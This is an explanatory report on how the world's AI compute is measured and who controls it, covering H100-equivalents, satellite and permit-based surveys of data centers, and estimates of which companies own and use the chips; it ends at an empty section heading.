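# Who controls the world's AI supercomputers and compute capacity?

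## What AI compute is, how it is counted, and what it means to control it

AI compute is the computing capacity that companies and governments use to develop and run artificial intelligence. Nearly all of it comes from AI chips, which are processors built for the calculations in AI models. The best known are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the US company Nvidia. Google designs the TPU, Amazon the Trainium, and Huawei in China the Ascend. The chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), and the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, use hundreds of thousands of them. Whoever has the chips therefore has a large influence on who can develop advanced AI and how quickly.

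No public register lists who controls the world's AI compute, and companies publish a few figures but keep most to themselves. Much of what outsiders know comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates the world's stock of compute from satellite images, building permits, company accounts and customs records. Any inventory goes out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chip production* estimates that the stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that pace, a count that was complete a year ago covers less than a third of the chips' combined computing power today.

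### What the chips do, and why they stand together

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. To process a text, a computer converts it into numbers and multiplies these by the parameters, layer after layer. Peake's *AI Chip Architectures* describes the transformer, the design behind today's language models, as a sequence of matrix multiplications with some simpler operations in between. Each matrix multiplication consists of a huge number of small multiplications and additions, most of which can happen at the same time. An AI chip does many thousands of them at once, while an ordinary processor does only a few at a time. According to Peake, even Google's first TPU ran neural networks 29 times as fast as an ordinary processor.

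Developers need the chips for two jobs. The first is training, in which they feed the model text, compare its prediction of each next word with the actual word, adjust the parameters slightly, and repeat this over trillions of words. A large training run would take thousands of years on a single chip, so developers split it across tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. These chips have to exchange results at every step, and one slow connection delays all the others. This is the main reason developers put so many chips on one campus and join them with special high-speed links.

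The other job is inference, which is running a finished model for its users. Requests from different users do not depend on one another, so a company can spread them over many sites. But a large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so each copy still needs a group of closely linked chips.

The need for electricity also leads companies to concentrate their chips at a few very large sites. An H100, the Nvidia chip used for much of the AI boom after ChatGPT, draws up to 700 watts, so a million of them draw up to 700 megawatts. A whole data center draws roughly twice as much as its chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a database of who holds the world's AI chips. A site with a million H100s would therefore need up to about 1.4 gigawatts, more than a typical nuclear reactor produces. Few places can supply this much, so a company that finds one tends to install as many chips there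 as the power supply allows.

### The H100-equivalent

The usual measure of a chip's power is FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations it can perform per second. Counting chips alone would be misleading, because a new one does several times the work of an old one. A FLOP/s figure means little without the number format, which is how many bits the chip uses for each number. Chips handle 8-bit numbers faster than 16-bit numbers, but with less precision. Baseten's *Hardware*, a guide from a company that runs AI models for others, gives the rule of thumb that FLOP/s double when the number of bits halves. Comparing one chip's 8-bit figure with another's 16-bit figure therefore introduces an error of about a factor of two.

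Epoch AI fixes the format at 8 bits and expresses everything in H100-equivalents (H100e):

H100e = (peak 8-bit operations per second of the chip ÷ peak 8-bit operations per second of an H100) × number of chips

Epoch illustrates the conversion with Google's TPUv7. Google rates the chip at about 4,600 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and Nvidia rates the H100 at about 2,000 trillion, so one million TPUv7s count as roughly 2.3 million H100 equivalents (H100e).

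Epoch uses each chip's "dense" 8-bit rate, or its 16-bit rate if the chip cannot calculate in 8 bits. Chipmakers often advertise a rate twice as high as the dense one, which a chip reaches only if half of the numbers are zeros that it can skip.

The unit lets analysts combine Nvidia, Google and Huawei chips in one total using only the chips' specifications and the number of each. The specifications are public, but the number of chips usually isn't, which causes most of the uncertainty in compute estimates.

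### What a peak rating leaves out

Peak FLOP/s is the upper limit on a chip's arithmetic speed. Well-tuned software reaches a third to a half of that peak, and poorly tuned software perhaps a tenth. Peak figures still allow reasonable comparisons of large companies' training capacity, provided their engineers are about equally good. They are less reliable for inference, where something other than arithmetic speed often limits the chip.

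A model can process all the words in a prompt together, and the chip's arithmetic speed is then the bottleneck. But the model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip has to fetch the parameters from memory again for each token, which leaves its arithmetic units idle much of the time. An operator can use each fetch to serve many users at once, but each user then gets the answer more slowly.

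The same class of hardware, with the same FLOP/s rating, can produce very different amounts of output depending on how many requests it handles at once. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) compares test results for Nvidia's new Vera Rubin system. With 1,536 requests at once, the system produced about 48,900 tokens per second, or 32 for each user. With five requests, it produced about 800 per second, or 161 for each user, so total output differed sixtyfold.

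Recent evidence suggests that newer chips, at least in the newest Nvidia systems, do better at inference than their FLOP/s alone would imply, largely because Nvidia now links many more chips into one tight group. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, an older study, gave reason to expect the opposite, since it found that the speed of chips' memory doubled only every 4.1 years while the speed of their arithmetic doubled every 2.3.

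*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, November 2026) presents Epoch's Inference Performance Index, which accounts for memory and the links between chips as well as FLOP/s. The index focuses on AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks using other software. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI systems, describes coding agents that run for hundreds of turns and routinely carry along more than 100,000 tokens of earlier text, which takes up memory. Nexithon Technologies, citing the index, reports that on such work a GB300, a recent Nvidia chip, has about 25 times the capacity of an H100 but only 2.5 times the 8-bit FLOP/s. Links between chips also affect capacity, since chips of the same generation each provide about 1.9 times as much in groups of 72 as in groups of eight.

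The index is a modelled estimate, but measurements also show gains far beyond the FLOP/s ratio. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX v2* found that GB300 racks performed up to 65 times as well as H100s, with both running at 8-bit precision. The 65-fold figure is for the most favourable conditions, so it is compatible with a typical factor of 25.

Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, applied the index to all the chips sold and found that capacity for agent workloads grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. The index can also change which company ranks ahead. If one company has only GB300s and another has only H100s, and both have the same total in H100e, the first can run about ten times as many agents. H100e is also a misleading measure of Nvidia's H20, which the company designed for the Chinese market around US export controls. An H20 counts as about 0.15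 H100e, although it reads from memory faster than an H100 does.

No other single number is clearly better than the H100e. The index depends on the workload its makers chose. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that memory speed alone fails for some designs. Chips from Groq and Cerebras keep their memory on the chip, so statistics on separate memory modules leave them out, even though Groq's chip moves data roughly 15 times as fast as Nvidia's B200. The H100e remains the common unit for estimates of who has compute. It is a reasonable guide to who could train a large model, but only a rough guide to who could serve the most users.

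### Four kinds of control

A company can control AI compute by owning chips or by using someone else's under contract. A state can control it by having chips on its territory, whoever owns them. Either may also be able to cut off the supply of new chips. The answer to who controls compute depends on which kind of control is meant.

The owner of AI chips decides who can use them and at what price. Ownership can be hard to assign, because outside investors or the data center's developer often hold a share through a joint venture, and chips may serve as collateral for loans. Epoch AI therefore attributes ownership without strict legal or financial criteria. By its count, the hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own most of the world's AI compute.

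The user decides what the chips compute. Most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, and Epoch AI's ownership figures assign rented chips to the cloud company that rents them out. Because a ranking of owners therefore does not show which developers use the most compute, Epoch added a separate database of users, described in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A user's control depends on its contract. A developer with exclusive use of a whole site for many years has almost as much control as an owner, while one that rents by the month can lose its chips to a higher bidder.

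Territory matters because the state where a data center stands can inspect it, regulate it or, in an extreme case, shut it down. The owner's nationality is a poor guide to location. US hyperscalers often build abroad, and Chinese companies can rent compute outside China. Ownership by a country's companies is also different from ownership by its government. When Epoch AI lists compute under "China", it means chips that went to companies based there.

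Cutting off a buyer's supply of chips leaves its existing compute intact but shrinks its share of the world total as that total grows. Suppose a company has 10% of the world's compute and can buy no more. If the world total keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, the company's share falls to about 3% after one year and below 1% after two.

At Stargate Abilene, a very large data center in Texas, different parties hold the four kinds of control. Crusoe, a company that develops data centers, and the investment firm Blue Owl co-own the site. Oracle buys the chips, which fits its general practice. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the ownership estimates, Oracle leases its data centers and has told investors that the vast majority of its capital spending goes on computing equipment. OpenAI uses the chips to train and run its models. US law applies to all of these companies. The supply of further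 chips depends on Nvidia, which designs them, and on TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures them.

So the same chips count as Oracle's in a table of owners, OpenAI's in a table of users and American in a table of countries. Crusoe and Blue Owl appear in none of the three, though the chips could not run without their building. All three tables are correct, but adding Oracle's compute to OpenAI's would count the same chips twice, and Oracle's place among the owners doesn't show that it could train a model to rival OpenAI's. Oracle could in principle withhold the chips, but doing so would break a contract with one of its most important customers. The US government could restrict what either company does with them.

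### Why governments care about compute

Compute governance is the use of rules on chips and data centers to observe or steer the development of AI. Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, made the case that compute suits this purpose better than the other ingredients of AI, which are data, algorithms and skilled people. They named four properties:

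- Compute is detectable. Training a leading model takes a great many chips and a great deal of electricity, which are hard to hide.
- It is excludable. A chip is a physical object that a seller can refuse to deliver, whereas anyone who obtains an algorithm or a dataset can copy it.
- It is quantifiable. Officials can count chips and multiply by what each can do.
- Its supply chain is concentrated. A handful of companies design the chips, TSMC makes most of the advanced ones, and a single Dutch company, ASML, builds the most advanced machines for printing them.

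Sastry and colleagues also warned that badly designed rules could invade privacy and concentrate power in the wrong hands.

All four properties are matters of degree, and the evidence on who has compute also helps show how far each one holds. If compute is detectable, researchers with satellite images and permits should be able to find most of the large sites, and the share they miss measures how much can stay hidden. Company accounts help show whether compute is quantifiable in practice. The tenfold gap between a GB300's rating in FLOP/s and its rating for agent work calls for some caution about quantifying compute, since a legal threshold in one unit may miss a buildup that is obvious in the other.

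On concentration, Epoch AI finds that Nvidia chips make up over 60% of all AI compute, and Google's and Amazon's make up much of the rest. Excludability is the hardest of the four to judge from published figures. Epoch's estimate of Chinese compute leaves out smuggled chips, so it cannot show how well export controls keep chips out of China. Judging that requires trade statistics and court cases.

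## Surveys of individual sites: how large AI supercomputers have become

The most direct way to find out who has AI compute is to survey individual sites. Before 2025, there was little public data on them. The Top500, a ranking of supercomputers, depends on voluntary submissions and tests 64-bit arithmetic, which AI models hardly use. Cloud companies have little reason to take an expensive system out of service for the test, and Chinese owners stopped submitting theirs in 2022. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, therefore compiled their own list from company announcements, news reports and other public sources.

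### The 2025 survey

The survey counted a system if it was on one campus, used chips suited to training AI, and had at least 1% of the leading system's performance at the time. By March 2025 this minimum was about 2,000 H100 equivalents. The survey did not require fast links between the chips, because owners rarely describe their networks and can upgrade a poor one for perhaps 10–20% of the system's cost.

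The researchers ran automated Google searches for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "H100 cluster", in 12-day windows from 2019 to early 2025. A language model extracted about 2,500 possible systems from the more than 20,000 web pages found. The researchers checked these by hand and added others from existing lists, while two Chinese-speaking analysts searched for systems in China. The resulting dataset covers 501 systems from 2019 to 2025. To measure growth, the researchers used only the 57 that ranked among the world's ten most powerful when they started up.

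The table shows the yearly growth they found, with the leading systems of 2019 and early 2025 for comparison.

| Measure | Growth per year | Summit (2019) | Colossus (March 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 2.5× | 3,500 H100e | 200,000 H100e |
| Number of chips | 1.6× | 27,648 | 200,000 |
| Performance per chip | 1.6× | 0.13 H100e | 1 H100e |
| Power | 2.0× | 13 MW | 300 MW |
| Hardware cost (2025 dollars) | 1.9× | $200 million | $7 billion |

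Summit is a US government machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, built for science. Colossus belongs to Elon Musk's company xAI, now SpaceXAI, which built it to train AI models. Colossus had 57 times Summit's performance but needed only 23 times the power, because chips had become more efficient.

A 57-fold increase over six years is about 1.9-fold a year, well below the 2.5-fold in the table. The rate is lower because Summit, like several other large scientific machines of 2017 and 2018, was far above the trend line for later systems. The growth rate of the record therefore depends heavily on the starting year.

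Few owners publish their power needs, so Pilz and colleagues estimated most of them from the chips. For Colossus the calculation is:

200,000 chips × 700 W × 2.03 × 1.10 ≈ 313 MW

The factor 2.03 covers the rest of the servers and the network, and 1.10 covers cooling and other losses in the building. The cost figures are rougher, since large buyers negotiate discounts in private. Pilz and colleagues expect 90% of their cost estimates to be within a factor of three of the true value.

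### Companies overtake governments

In 2019 companies owned less than 40% of the performance in the survey. By 2025 they owned about 80%, governments and universities owned about 15%, and the rest was in mixed ownership. The real shift may be larger, because governments publish more about their machines than companies do. The performance of the leading company systems grew 2.7-fold a year, and that of the leading public systems grew 1.9-fold. El Capitan, the largest public system in the survey, had 22% of the performance of Colossus and cost about $600 million, less than a tenth of what Colossus cost.

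Pilz and colleagues see two problems with this. First, academic researchers, who have traditionally provided independent scrutiny of AI, can no longer work with the largest systems. They can rent chips from cloud companies, but renting more than a few thousand is usually too expensive even for a short time, so they study smaller models. Second, governments know less than they did when national laboratories ran the largest machines. Officials knew what those machines could do, but now they may not know how much compute their own country has or how quickly the models trained on it are improving.

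### What the survey missed

The survey covered an estimated 10–20% of the AI supercomputer capacity that existed in March 2025. Coverage was very uneven. The survey included 20–37% of all H100s but less than 4% of Google's TPUs, because Nvidia's customers tend to announce their purchases, while Google used its chips internally and had little reason to publicize more than a few large systems. It also included 43% of Meta's reported chips but none of Apple's.

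For this reason the researchers did not rank companies, but they trusted the shift from public to private ownership, which is too large for gaps in the data to explain. They also trusted the country shares (about 75% for the United States and 15% for China), which they could check against other data. The growth rates are less reliable, because one missing record-setting system can change them. Only about half of the 25 largest training runs could plausibly have been done on a system in the data.

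The list continues as an online database. In *GPU Clusters*, Pilz, Rahman and colleagues renamed it because it includes clusters that do work other than AI. They publish the Chinese entries without names and with rounded figures to protect their sources.

### From cooling equipment to chips

A survey of announcements mostly covers what owners want to make known. Epoch's newer database, AI Data Centers, also relies on satellite images and permits. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) explains that this works because chips worth billions of dollars would overheat without massive chillers, which are hard to hide.

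Researchers start with a rough location, usually from the news. When the New York Times reported that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land. They found long buildings there and matched them to an Amazon data center they already knew of in Indiana. Warehouses can look similar from above, so researchers also look for cooling units with fans, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation.

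Next they date the construction. Free images from the Sentinel-2 satellite are too coarse to show equipment, but they are taken often enough to show when a company clears the land and puts on the roofs. Commercial images with 30 cm pixels or better show individual fans. Permits provide some of the missing information. A data center normally needs an air quality permit for its diesel generators, and the application lists each generator and its capacity.

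The researchers then convert the cooling equipment into electricity. From the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, Epoch AI worked out how much heat a unit can remove given its type, its size and the number of its fans. Nearly all the electricity that a computer uses turns into heat, so cooling capacity indicates power:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

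The overhead allows for heat from sources other than the computers, such as power supplies and lighting. At a Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the building stated the flow of cooling water, which converts to almost exactly the same figure. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, however, the method first gave a badly wrong figure of 1.5 GW for one building because the researchers had mistaken one type of cooling unit for another. They now expect 80% of their IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

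The last step is from power to chips:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead for servers and network)

If the owner has not disclosed the type of chip, Epoch AI assumes whatever the company was buying about three months earlier.

Stargate Abilene can be used to check this step because its developer, Crusoe, disclosed both the power and the number of chips. Each of the eight buildings has 103 MW of IT power. Nvidia's Blackwell chips draw about 1.2 kW each, and multiplying by about 1.74 for overhead gives roughly 49,000 chips per building. Crusoe's figure is 50,000, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). Each chip counts as about 2.5 H100e, so a building has about 127,000 H100e. Four buildings were running in May 2026, with a total of 412 MW and 509,000 H100e, or about 1,235 H100e per megawatt.

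The same four buildings need about 590 MW once cooling is included, which gives only about 865 H100e per megawatt. Companies often announce a number of megawatts without saying whether it includes cooling, so a reader who guesses wrong can get this ratio wrong by about 40%.

The dates are less well supported than the power figures. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the whole site at 824 MW and 1,019,000 H100e from 1 November 2026. Oracle told investors in September that it had delivered six buildings, but the researchers could date the other two only from how the buildings looked. In March, Building 8 looked roughly as Building 3 had seven months before it opened, so they estimated that Building 8 would open seven months later.

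### Faster growth since 2024

With these data, Epoch AI found that the record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. Pilz and colleagues had found a doubling every nine months, but their figure covers all owners, measures 16-bit performance and starts in 2019, when government machines still led. For company systems alone, each measured in its fastest number format, their survey gives about 3.0-fold a year, which is closer to Epoch's rate. Epoch's estimate rests on only ten record-setting observations. When its researchers varied the sizes and dates within their likely errors, they mostly got rates between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year.

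Power has grown more slowly than compute. Epoch AI estimates that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months, or grown 2.3-fold a year, based on only six records. The rest of the growth in compute comes from chips that do more computation per watt.

Growth at this faster pace has already exceeded the survey's forecast. Pilz and colleagues extended their trends from Colossus to June 2026, which gave the figures in the table below. Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's second site in Memphis, reached 946 MW of IT power in the middle of that month. The total power and hardware cost in the right-hand column follow from Epoch's usual ratios.

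| | Forecast for June 2026 | Colossus 2, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 500,000 H100e | about 1.1 million H100e |
| Power, including cooling | 600 MW | about 1.3 GW |
| Hardware cost | $14 billion | about $25 billion |

All three forecasts were too low by roughly a factor of two, partly because Pilz and colleagues used the growth rate for all owners. Their rate for companies, 2.7-fold a year, would have given about 690,000 H100e, which is still too low but much closer.

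In late November 2026, Colossus 2 was still the largest site by compute, with 1.11 million H100e, according to Epoch AI. That is more than all the US systems in the 2025 survey combined. New Carlisle in Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic, was the largest by power, at 1,037 MW. It had only 818,000 H100e because Amazon's Trainium chips provide less compute per watt.

The survey's forecast for 2030 is a single system with two million chips, 20 million H100e and a power need of 9 GW. No site under construction comes close to that size. The largest in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* is Fairwater Wisconsin, which should reach 2.3 GW of IT power in 2028, or about 2.7 GW with cooling. This is somewhat more than the 2 GW that Pilz and colleagues projected for that year, but only about half of what the trend since 2024 would predict, so growth may be slowing.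 Reaching 9 GW by mid-2030 would take another tripling in two years. Pilz and colleagues doubted that one site would use that much power, since 9 GW is the output of nine nuclear reactors and more than any industrial facility uses. They expected companies to spread training over several sites instead.

Plans also tend to be scaled back or delayed. In *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), Uptime Institute expects companies to build half of the proposed data centers above 100 MW, and half of those to reach their planned power, so that only a quarter of the planned power comes into use. Epoch lists a planned site only once construction has started, but its forecasts from November 2025 were still a little early. It expected New Carlisle to pass 1 GW of total power in January 2026, Colossus 2 in February and Abilene in July. It later estimated these dates as March, June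 and November.

### How much compute stays out of sight

Epoch AI estimates the share of the world's AI compute it covers by dividing the compute at the sites it tracks by an estimate of the total from all AI chips sold. In November 2025, its first 13 sites held about 15% of the world total. By September 2026, the share was 44% across 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and on 3 December it was 46%. Both the compute at the sites and the world total are uncertain, and the 90% range for the December figure is 30% to 79%.

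Coverage tripled in 13 months while the world's stock of chips was also growing fast. This suggests that much of the compute was missing from the earlier count because nobody had yet done the work of finding it, not because it was hidden. Analysts with more money already look at far more sites. According to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* (2026), SemiAnalysis sells access to a model that uses permits, property records and software that reads satellite images to track 5,000 data centers.

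Some compute is harder to find. Amazon's standard data center can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips but has no obvious fans outside. Many places do not put permits online. Only three of the 86 sites were in China, which Globaia's *The Build-out*, a visualisation of the data, attributes to the limits of what open sources can verify. Huawei's site at Horinger, one of those the researchers measured in China, has about 7% of the compute of Colossus 2. Satellite images also do not show who is using the chips.

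Small sites may be the biggest gap in Epoch's database, and the gap is growing as chips need less power for the same compute. Epoch generally includes US sites only from about 100 MW. In September 2024, Colossus became the largest AI data center in Epoch's records with its first 100,000 H100e, which needed 139 MW of IT power. With Abilene's chips, the same compute would need about 80 MW, so a new site with that much compute would generally be left out.

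A developer could also split a training run across several such sites. Pilz and colleagues cite reports that Google and OpenAI did this for Gemini 1.0 and GPT-4.5. But Epoch AI wrote in June 2026 that clusters spanning several campuses were uncommon and had been demonstrated only below the largest scale. If they become common, the size of the largest campus will no longer show how large a model a company can train.

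### A fixed threshold for reporting

The US government briefly tried to get this information from the owners. In October 2023, President Biden ordered anyone with a computing cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second to report it. That is about 50,500 H100e at 8-bit precision. The largest system in the survey for mid-2023 had about a seventh of that capacity, so the rule was aimed at machines that companies had yet to build. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

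By then at least six US sites in Epoch AI's data were above the threshold. By June 2026 there were 31, plus three abroad. These counts treat each site as one cluster, which may not always be right, but the number has clearly risen. Colossus 2 now has 22 times the threshold. A company using current chips can reach the threshold with about 41 MW, less than half the minimum size Epoch looks for in the United States. A rule meant for a few exceptional machines would now cover many ordinary ones, including some that officials could easily miss if the owner did not report them.

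A government could instead tie the threshold to the leading system, as Pilz and colleagues did in their definition. The list would then grow more slowly, but older systems would no longer have to be reported even though they are as capable as before.

Many of the official records researchers now use come from local rules on air, water and construction. They describe generators and buildings but usually not chips. These records are also becoming less informative about power, because the largest AI sites increasingly install much less backup capacity than they need at full load. Pilz and colleagues suggest requiring companies to report the performance of their largest systems and the total extent of their infrastructure. The total matters because a company could keep each of its clusters below a threshold and still have more compute than a rival with one very large site.

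## Company accounts: which firms own the compute and which use it

Company accounts cover far more chips than satellite surveys, which find large sites one by one. A chipmaker's revenue includes sales of every AI chip, even those that go to data centers too small to notice from above. Epoch AI uses chipmakers' accounts to estimate how many chips exist, then works out which companies own them and which developers use them.

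### From revenue to chips

Nvidia reports its data center revenue every quarter and separates computing products from networking. Its comments to investors indicate roughly how much of the computing revenue comes from each chip model. Epoch's researchers estimate how many chips Nvidia sold by dividing each model's revenue by an estimated price, which they take from press reports and analysts. In the quarter to January 2025, for example, Nvidia sold about $11 billion of its new Blackwell chips. At $33,000 to $42,000 each, that is 260,000 to 330,000 chips.

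Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later said that the company had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million Blackwells by October 2025, not counting China. The researchers' model gave 4.3 million and 2.5 million. Huang's figures are not a fully independent check on the model, because the researchers had adjusted their Hopper prices partly based on them.

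Google buys its TPUs from Broadcom, which turns Google's designs into finished chips. Broadcom's revenue from custom AI chips was about $13 billion in 2025, and about $12 billion of this probably came from Google. To get a price per chip, the researchers estimate what a TPU costs to make and add Broadcom's profit margin:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

At a 60% margin, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500. A TPUv7 costs about $5,000 to make, and Google pays roughly $12,000 for it.

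The method works least well for Amazon, whose accounts do not show what it spends on Trainium chips. In January 2026 the researchers estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, based mainly on the size of its data centers. A month later Amazon said it had 1.4 million. The estimate was about 1.8 times Amazon's figure, while most of the ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* allow for an error of about 1.5-fold in either direction.

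### From chips to owners

Nvidia does not publish how much each customer buys, but it has told investors several times that large cloud companies account for about half of its data center revenue. Epoch AI assumes these are Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, and uses analysts' estimates to divide the revenue among them and Meta. For instance, Bloomberg's analysts put Microsoft at 19% of Nvidia's total revenue. Data centers bring in about 88% of that total, so Microsoft's share of data center revenue is about 21%.

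The researchers then compared the results with each company's capital spending. Analysts had estimated that Meta accounted for about 11% of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2024. At the same share in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's investments just as Meta was expanding in AI. The researchers found this implausible and raised Meta's 2025 share to about 13%. Their other estimates for 2025 were 21% for Microsoft, 9% each for Amazon and Google, and 7–8% for Oracle.

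A company's share of the revenue is slightly lower than its share of the chips if it gets a bulk discount. The correction is:

factor = (1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

Here h is the hyperscalers' share of the market and d is their discount. Suppose hyperscalers buy half of all chips at $27,000 each, 10% less than the $30,000 everyone else pays. The average price is then $28,500. Dividing a hyperscaler's spending by this average undercounts its chips, and the true number is 28,500 ÷ 27,000 ≈ 1.06 times as high. With a discount of 5% the factor is 1.03, so the correction matters much less than the uncertainty about prices and shares.

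The ownership of Google's and Amazon's own chips is simpler to determine. The researchers assign all TPUs to Google and all Trainium chips to Amazon, which was reasonable up to the end of 2025. But Anthropic has since ordered $21 billion worth of TPUs directly from Broadcom. If deliveries go to plan, Anthropic will own 10–20% of the TPUs made in 2026.

### Who owned what at the end of 2025

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI chips with the combined computing power of about 20 million Nvidia H100s (20 million H100e). The five hyperscalers owned 71% of this capacity, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone had about 5 million H100e, a quarter of the world total, and almost 4 million of that came from TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Meta had about 2.3 million H100e, which leaves roughly 7 million for Microsoft, Amazon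 and Oracle together.

The next largest owner was probably CoreWeave, with about 850,000 H100e. It is the biggest of the neoclouds, which are cloud companies that specialise in AI chips. The estimate is one of the better supported because CoreWeave discloses its power capacity. At typical rental prices, the chips that Epoch AI thinks CoreWeave was running would have earned $4.9 billion in 2025, close to the $5.1 billion it reported. SpaceX's two Colossus sites had about 550,000 H100e, and Chinese companies had just over 5% of the world total.

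About a quarter of Nvidia's compute, or a sixth of the world's, belongs to owners that the database does not list. They include dozens of smaller neoclouds, many outside the United States and some with government backing. They also include Tesla, which says it has 120,000 H100e for training.

Epoch AI lowered its estimate for this unlisted group, "Other", on 15 April 2026 after finding a double count. According to its *Changelog* (2026), it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the category, which inflated the world total by about 1 million H100e, or 5%. The correction left each named company's chip count unchanged but raised its share of the total by about a twentieth. Google's 5 million H100e went from about 24% of the total to 25%, and "Other" shrank from about a fifth to a sixth. The hyperscalers hold 71% of the corrected total and would have held about 68% of the inflated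 one. However, the 6 April announcement had already put them at over 70%, so the error does not seem to have affected that figure.

These shares will soon be out of date. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 met the demand that ChatGPT had created. The earlier figure of 3.3-fold a year is for the total stock since 2022, so it includes the 2023 surge. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth of the stock will gradually slow to that rate. Even at that rate, 20 million H100e would become about 50 million by the end of 2026. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped TPUs totaling 2 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That is more than half the capacity of Google's entire TPU fleet at the end of 2025.

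### From power to users

Cloud companies do not publish which customer uses which chips, so the accounts of chipmakers and owners contain little information about users. The best evidence of OpenAI's use is the power capacity it has disclosed, which rose from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to turn this into chips. OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on contracts of several years. The researchers therefore assume that the capacity it added each year had the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales a few months earlier. By the end of 2025, this gives about three Hoppers for every two Blackwells. A Hopper needs 1,453 watts of IT power and counts as 1 H100e, while a Blackwell needs 2,090 watts and counts as 2.53:

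- Three Hoppers and two Blackwells need about 8,540 watts and count as 8.06 H100e.
- This is about 945 H100e per megawatt.
- 1,900 MW × 945 ≈ 1.8 million H100e.

The full model also includes some older chips and allows for errors in the inputs, and its median is 1.74 million. OpenAI's power had tripled each year, but its compute had grown about fourfold a year because newer chips do more per watt. The main risk to the estimate is that OpenAI's figures might include cooling. The researchers give this a 10% probability, and the total would then be a little over 1 million. Their second estimate, based on the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud compute in 2025, is 1.64 million.

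The table has the estimates for the five developers that probably had the most compute at the end of 2025.

| Developer | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million H100e | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million H100e | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million H100e | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million H100e | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.64 million H100e | 0.59–0.79 million |

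The ranges for OpenAI and DeepMind overlap too much to tell which was ahead. Anthropic's figure rests mainly on an OpenAI memo to investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW, or about three-quarters of OpenAI's. OpenAI is a competitor and so not an ideal source, and Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute in 2025. Part of the gap between the capacity and spending ratios may be because Anthropic grew fastest late in the year and Trainium chips are cheap. Anthropic also had about 470,000 H100e at Amazon's New Carlisle site, which supports a total of around a million.

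What to count is somewhat ambiguous. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, and the compute it uses for this could be up to a quarter as much as OpenAI's own. The table excludes this compute because OpenAI neither pays for the chips nor decides what they do. The table includes the chips on which Amazon and Google run Anthropic's models for their customers, because Anthropic pays for them.

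### Why Google's chips are not all DeepMind's

DeepMind belongs to the company with the most compute in the world but can use less than half of it. Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025. New chips take weeks or months to install, so Epoch AI assumes that about 69% were running. Google's finance chief has said that around half of the company's AI compute serves Google Cloud. The researchers estimate that DeepMind's models take up 35% of the cloud half, mostly because businesses use Gemini there, and that DeepMind's research and consumer products take up 57% of the other half:

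- DeepMind's share: 0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%
- DeepMind's compute: 5 million × 0.69 × 46% ≈ 1.6 million H100e

Much of the remaining cloud compute goes to outside customers, including Anthropic, which competes with DeepMind. Google also needs chips for advertising, search and other services. The 35% and the 57% are largely guesses, and DeepMind's share could be between a third and two-thirds. Meta's split is also largely a guess, but about half of its compute probably goes to the systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see.

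The five developers probably used less than half of the world's compute at the end of 2025, though possibly not much less. The median estimates for the five add up to about 6.1 million H100e, but their share depends on how long chips take to install. If the delay is three months, about 16 million H100e were running worldwide, and the five used 38%. If it is six months, about 12 million were running, including fewer of Google's and Meta's own chips. That lowers the total for the five to about 5.7 million, or 47%.

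Nobody has a good breakdown of the rest. Some of it must go to smaller developers, companies that run freely available models, and makers of image, video, biology and robotics models.

### Colossus 1

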